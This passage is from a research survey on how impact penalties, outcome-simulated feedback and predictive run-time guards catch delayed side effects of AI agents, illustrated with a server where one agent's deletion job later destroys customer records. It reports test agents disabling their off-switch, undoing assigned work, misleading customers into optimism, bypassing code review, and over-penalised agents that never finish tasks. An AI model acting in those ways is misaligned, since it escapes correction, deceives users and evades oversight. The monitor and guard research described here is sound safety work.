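where d measures how far the current state differs from a *baseline*, the state used for comparison, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline has a similar role to the default action in definitions of harm.

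The simplest baseline is the starting state. On the server, A would be penalized for every irreversible change since Monday morning, including changes by other agents, so it would have a reason to stop those agents from working. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which an agent with this baseline takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it.

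The *inaction baseline* is the state that would now exist if the agent had never acted. Using it avoids penalising the agent for changes made by others, but can lead the agent to undo what it was asked to do. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. In the same way, A could free the disk, collect the reward and fill the disk up again.

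The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the same step it gets the reward, so it has no reason to break the vase later. But this baseline misses delayed effects. Immediately after A installs the job, the server differs from the baseline by one line in a timetable file. By Thursday the job is in the baseline too, so its deletions don't count as deviations.

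The other choice is how to measure the difference. An early measure asked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so breaking one vase cost as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = average over states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0),

where R(s; x) is near 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all.

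*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures instead how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could achieve on goal i after action a. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve these goals and multiply it by a strength λ. The goals can be random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect, because damage to an environment tends to interfere with many goals at once.

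One of their examples shows why delay is a problem. An agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose the only other goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With their experimental discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at step 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, because the agent then stays on forever. Doing nothing at step 1 is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at step 2. The penalty for disabling it at step 1 is the difference between these values, which is only 1.

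An *inaction rollout* corrects this by projecting what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. An agent that first disabled the switch is still on several steps later and can expect another 250, while an agent that did nothing throughout is off and can expect 0, so the penalty is now 250. In five small grid worlds, the version with rollouts and a stepwise baseline avoided every side effect, while a version with only the one-step comparison disabled the off-switch.

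These rollouts used a perfect model of a very small world. On the server, the result depends on what the model includes. Take keeping the customer records, worth 100, as the only other goal, and ignore the scaling:

| What the model includes | Expected loss with the job | Expected loss without it | Penalty for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock; the records are already in the folder and will soon be old enough to delete | 100 | 0 | 100 |
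| The clock; the records are somewhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The clock and other agents, with a 2% chance that one moves the records | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A rollout catches a timer, because time passes even when A does nothing, but it misses a hazard that needs B unless the model includes B. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to allow for other agents' responses, but those responses still have to be predicted. Once the model includes B, the penalty is again 2 and depends on the same forecast, which might be learned. The rollout must also be long enough to include the harm. Turner and colleagues compared the two branches at one future step, so a comparison on Wednesday would miss Thursday's loss. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving later ones less weight.

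The stepwise baseline has a further drawback for latent hazards. Suppose A changes its mind on Tuesday and removes the job. Doing nothing would have left an expected loss of 2, and the removal reduces it to 0. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction, so A would incur another penalty of 2 for cleaning up. Relative reachability penalises only reductions, so it would add no penalty. But in the off-switch test, agents penalised only for reductions disabled the switch, because staying on *increased* what they could achieve.

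Both methods can also be too cautious. In the grid worlds, reaching the target ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. With λ above 1, the penalty outweighed the reward and the agent never finished its task. A has a similar problem, because it must delete files to free the disk, and deletion is usually irreversible. The penalty has to be weak enough to let A delete some files but strong enough to protect the customer records.

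Later work kept the basic design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline for its side-effect penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They identify three limits of the original: it needs the best achievable return for every other goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of violations. In their version, several *overseers*, such as smaller language models, score each proposed action and a cautious alternative such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. After each action, the system updates λ:

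new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the target rate of losses and η is the step size. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

The guarantee assumes that a sufficiently cautious agent soon stops causing losses. Latent hazards can break this assumption. If A has already installed 20 jobs, they will keep deleting files even if A does nothing from Tuesday onwards. The system would raise λ after each loss, although greater caution could no longer prevent the next one. While no losses appear, the system would lower λ and allow A to install more jobs.

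### Reducing harm without reducing help

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured how much useful work a harm penalty prevents. Two agents worked on a shared codebase in which each owned some of the files, and a reviewer was supposed to approve changes that one agent needed in the other's files. When the reviewer was unavailable, the agents often made these changes for each other anyway. The researchers call such changes favours. In the tasks below, the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team, but a safe alternative always existed. Each condition had 200 tasks, and the last column is the product of the previous two.

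| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Report listing recently edited files after an error | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report naming the code that caused the error | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks with a harmful favour but also made the agents help less often. Naming the responsible code reduced that share almost as much, and the agents helped more often than before. The difference in harm between the two measures was too small for 200 tasks to show which was safer. The extra help wasn't purely a benefit, because every favour bypassed the review.

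In this experiment, the agents received the report soon after the harmful change and could act differently in the next task. But A's session ends on Monday, so a report sent on Friday that identifies A's line in the timetable file can influence A only if the company stores the report where A's later sessions will read it, or if the developer uses it in training.

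## Predicting delayed harm before the agent acts

A report that reaches A on Friday comes too late to save the lost records. To prevent the loss, someone has to foresee it while A or B is still deciding what to do. In training, developers can use simulations to show raters what an answer would probably lead to before the raters score it. At run time, a *predictive guardrail* uses simulation to forecast an action's later consequences and may block the action before it runs.

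### Showing raters the outcome

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge an answer before they can see its consequences, so they have to guess them, and the answer itself can influence the guess. A rater who read A's report on Monday, which said that the disk was free and would stay free, would probably score it highly.

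*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guess with a simulation. Its main test uses a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products. The customer can learn these features only by asking the assistant.

1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as an 8K screen. It questions the assistant and chooses a product or none.
2. A *world model*, meaning a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions, simulates the result, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
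3. The simulated customer compares two such conversations, knowing the outcome of each.
4. Training makes conversations like the preferred one more likely.

In both methods, the rating is a proxy for the customer's expected utility. Under RLHF, that expectation depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, so the assistant can raise it by making the customer too optimistic. RLHS bases the expectation on the world model's predictions instead. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the assistant gains nothing from making the customer too optimistic, even when the simulations are inaccurate.

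In a study with 200 people, half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on simulated outcomes. Participants rated their assistant right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

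| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two.

A television either has 8K or doesn't, so one simulation is enough to expose a false claim. A's job is harder to judge from one simulation. If one job in 50 ever causes a loss, 98% of simulated weeks would show the job working well, and raters might prefer it to a single clean-up. Simulating 200 weeks would give a 98% chance of at least one loss, but only if the world model accurately reflected how often other agents move old records. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex processes over a long period.

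### Training a guard to forecast and judge

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (July 2026) present a method for training a run-time guard. They trained their guard, Vanguard, from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

1. Language models invent tasks and tools and act out the runs without touching real systems. A reviewing model rejects runs that don't show the intended risk.
2. The researchers split each run at key decision points. GPT-5.5 summarises what happened after the split and labels the part before it. The label is "safe" if the task can continue without harm, "unsafe" if there is enough evidence that harm will follow, and "potentially unsafe" if there is a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. This produced 75,180 examples.
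3. The guard reads a partial run and writes eight alternative forecasts of what the agent will do next.
4. For each forecast, the same model makes eight judgments, choosing one of the three labels each time.
5. Training rewards both the judgments and the forecasts, using group comparisons as in GRPO.

The rewards are

judgment reward = 0.9 × correct label + 0.1 × correct format

forecast reward = 0.5 × similarity to what really happened + 0.5 × average judgment reward.

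The second formula links the two tasks by rewarding a forecast both for its similarity to the real continuation and for the labels it leads to. Suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.8 but leads to only two correct labels out of eight, all in the right format. Its reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.325, or about 0.56. Another forecast has a similarity of 0.6 but mentions the deletion that matters, and six of the eight labels are correct. Its reward is about 0.69, so training favours the second forecast.

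At run time, Vanguard writes a forecast at each step and then judges the run. It intervenes only when the label is "unsafe" and lets "potentially unsafe" actions through.

The table shows the share of unsafe runs on LPS-Bench, a set of 570 risky computer tasks, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed on AgentDojo, another benchmark.

| Guard | Unsafe runs, LPS-Bench | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo |
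|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-8B without the new training | 0.323 | 0.588 |
| Vanguard | 0.075 | 0.680 |
| Trained without forecasting | 0.211 | 0.526 |
| Trained to forecast, but no forecast at run time | 0.163 | 0.557 |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 0.484 | 0.639 |
| Vanguard, given the true future | 0.053 | 0.680 |

A guard trained only to judge, without forecasting, lowers the rate of unsafe runs from 0.842 to 0.211, about 82% of the total drop. Adding forecasting removes nearly two thirds of the remaining unsafe runs and makes the guard less likely to stop harmless work. Giving the guard the true future instead of a forecast prevents only about 13 more unsafe runs out of 570. That difference could be due to chance, since Xiong and colleagues trained and tested each version once.

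The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. The agent errors in Vanguard's training data, such as overlooked dependencies and false assumptions, closely match the LPS-Bench risk types that involve well-meaning users. The LPS-Bench score also counts only unsafe runs, so a guard that stopped every run would get the best possible score, zero. Xiong and colleagues measured task completion only on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks.

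Timing matters most for delayed harms. When Vanguard had access to only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, 49.8% of the runs were unsafe. This fell to 27.9% with access to half of each run and 15.1% with three quarters. Qwen3Guard, another guard, did better than Vanguard when limited to the first quarter, with 33.2% of runs unsafe.

### How often agents overlook later consequences

*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers nine types of risk, including malicious instructions hidden in files, vague requests and wasteful plans, so the unguarded figure of 0.842 isn't the rate at which agents overlook later consequences. A language model reads the complete record of each run and counts the run as safe only if every step meets the criterion written for that case. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 210 of the audited runs, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 202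 of those.

One of the nine types concerns later consequences, where the agent overlooks a hidden dependency between subtasks or does them in the wrong order, and so causes a safety violation or a financial loss. The 13 models tested were safe in 28.67% of these cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 61.82%, and Qwen3-32B, the model that Vanguard later guarded, scored 16.36%. The percentages imply about 55 cases of this type, so the best model's true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 73%.

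These cases all contain a trap, so the scores don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents, some newer, and judged 47.1% of the runs unsafe. A simulated user pressed the agents to break the rules, so many of those failures were not oversights.

### Estimating risk from recorded runs

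Vanguard forecasts in words. ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, developed, estimates a probability instead. Its designers describe the environment with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another and estimates

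P(next state j | state i) = (moves from i to j + 1) / (all moves from i + number of possible next states).

Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible event from getting a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the recorded runs. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or warns it and asks for a new plan.

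In simulated household tasks, an agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With θ = 0.9, warnings reduced unsafe runs to 14.07% and completed tasks to 47.74%. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. In simulated driving with θ = 0.7, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead.

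This design needs a time limit when applied to A's job. If nobody ever removes the job, even a small constant daily risk of a trigger makes the chance of staying safe forever zero. Without a limit, ProbGuard would flag every permanent job that carried any such risk.

The choice of facts matters even more because, as with TD learning, the estimate can reflect A's job only if the description of the server includes it. The paper acknowledges that too coarse a description can miss delayed effects. It used only 30 recorded runs per task, while its formal accuracy guarantee would require between 185 and about 100,000, depending on the setting and the strength of the guarantee.

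### Evidence against predictive guardrails

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a less favourable evaluation. It compares agents under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts the agent could request, and with a compulsory check that blocked risky actions and prompted the agent for a revision. The forecasts followed the design of *SafePred* (2026), an earlier guardrail that predicts an action's immediate effect and summarises later risks.

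The table compares results without forecasts to results with the compulsory check. All scores run from 0 to 100. "Safe success" means the agent completed a household task and passed its safety checks.

| Agent's model | Safety, digital workflows | Task completion, digital workflows | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
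| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The compulsory check made all four models safer on digital workflows, though three of them completed less work. In the household tasks, Gemini improved greatly, GLM got worse, and the other two changed too little to support a conclusion. Optional forecasts had mixed effects on digital workflows, changing safety by −3.4 to +2.6 points. Agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of those runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra never requested one in the household tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise found many agents reluctant to use such a tool, especially the more capable ones.

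Checking every action raised average token use 6.3-fold on digital workflows, from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, and 3.15-fold on household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs. Each model predicted whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. For later actions, several models missed many more of the risky ones and identified the broken rule less often. The decline was not steady for every model, and some recovered at later steps. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, but it is a poor measure when risky actions are rare. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but misses all five.

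In a third experiment, the researchers altered the forecasts before the agent saw them. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Reversing the forecast, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones looked safe, gave a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7, and an agent that does so little has few chances to break a rule.

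The result for irrelevant text is limited evidence against forecasting because that version removed the explanation but kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky. The check could therefore still block the same actions. The agent may not need the explanation, but the result doesn't show that the verdict was useless. With Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both safety and completion.

The researchers also replaced forecasts with real tests by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Safety violations continued, and Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Testing one action can't reveal harm that depends on later actions, so A's installation would pass the test.

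### Reconciling the two papers

The papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both find that a compulsory check makes agents safer on digital tasks. In the JANUS experiments, even the untrained Qwen3-8B reduced the rate of unsafe runs from 0.842 to 0.323, which fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that much of the safety gain comes from blocking actions. The papers also measure different outcomes. A run that a guard stops can count as a success on LPS-Bench, but the household tests require the agent to finish the task, so a stopped run can't count as a safe success there.

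Training probably explains part of the remaining gap. Vanguard learned to write forecasts that lead to correct judgments, while the forecasters in Zhao and colleagues' live tests were general models without this training. When Xiong and colleagues trained forecasting and judging separately, the guard did worse than the untrained model. A robotics paper, *WAtcher* (2026), also finds a modest benefit from forecasts. Its safety checker scored 92.0% on a benchmark without a forecast, 94.2% with one from a separate world model and 97.9% with one from the true simulator. The researchers retrained the checker for each source of forecasts, so it could learn how much to rely on each.

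In both papers, prediction was worse further ahead. Zhao and colleagues' forecasters were less reliable beyond the current action, and Vanguard did much worse when it saw only the start of a run. Neither paper tests a harm that appears days later in another agent's session. A direct comparison would run Vanguard on the November tests and replace its forecasts with irrelevant ones. If it remained just as safe and completed as much work, the benefit would come from training the judge rather than from the forecasts.

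### What a guard would need on Monday and on Thursday

A guard could save the customer records by stopping A's installation on Monday or B's move on Thursday. The two decisions require different information.

| Information | Monday, before A installs the job | Thursday, before B moves the records |
|---|---|---|
| What the job deletes | In A's command | On the server, but not in B's transcript |
| Which valuable files are at risk | Not yet known | In B's command |
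| Whether those files count as old | Not yet known | In their modification dates |
| Chance of a loss | About 2%, if the guard has good data on other agents | Almost certain, unless someone steps in |

On Monday, a guard could have determined that the job would outlast A's session, that the job would delete files by age regardless of their contents, and that nobody had asked for a permanent job. No guard could have predicted that B would move the records three days later. To estimate the risk, a guard would also have needed data on how often people and agents put old files in the folder and whether C was likely to check the job. If the free space might attract agents like B, as in state-induced risk amplification, an estimate based on past behaviour would be too low.

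Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, the company would have to weigh the expected loss against the value of the job, as with penalties set when a hazard is created. A guard limited to yes-or-no answers would be right 98% of the time if it predicted that the job would do no harm. Vanguard's label "potentially unsafe" describes the job well, but Vanguard doesn't block actions with that label. Blocking all such jobs would stop 49 harmless ones for each loss it prevented. A guard could also request a safer version, such as a job with an expiry date or one that moves files to a holding area.

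By Thursday, the guard needs information more than foresight to prevent the loss. If it knows about the job, it only has to predict that the job will run that night as usual. Xiong and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which an agent plans a driver update that would break software it had set up earlier. In their example, the guard's context includes the earlier set-up. Here, A's job does not appear in B's transcript, so a guard that read only the transcript would see a routine file move.

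*NEXUS* (2026) shows how much such missing context can matter. Its guard caught none of 95 dangerous steps when it judged each step separately, but caught all 95 when it could remember the session. It raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The researchers wrote these sessions for the test, so a perfect score is unlikely in practice. Session memory would still not be enough on the server, because A and B worked in different sessions. Giving the guard the whole week's log might not help, since Vanguard reads at most 6,000 characters of a run and could miss A's installation among hundreds of other commands. A current list of scheduled jobs would be shorter and more useful.

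The company could also test B's move on a copy of the server, with the clock set forward to Friday. The copy would lose the records that night. The same test on Monday would show only four nights of harmless deletions, because it would not include B's move.

*PASTABench* (2026), a test of when monitors interrupt an agent, marks the first point at which harm occurs or becomes unavoidable. On the server, that point comes on Thursday, so a guard could still prevent the harm by stopping B's move. But this would protect only those records, and the job would remain for the next agent, so the guard should also report the job to whoever can remove it.

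Before any agent moves files into a folder, the server could look up which jobs delete from that folder and ask for confirmation if the files match what those jobs delete. This simple rule could handle most of what Thursday's case requires without a language model. The company would have to run the check itself, because B's supplier may have no access to the list of jobs. It could then reserve language-model forecasts, which take more compute, for the few actions that leave something running after the session ends, such as A's installation.
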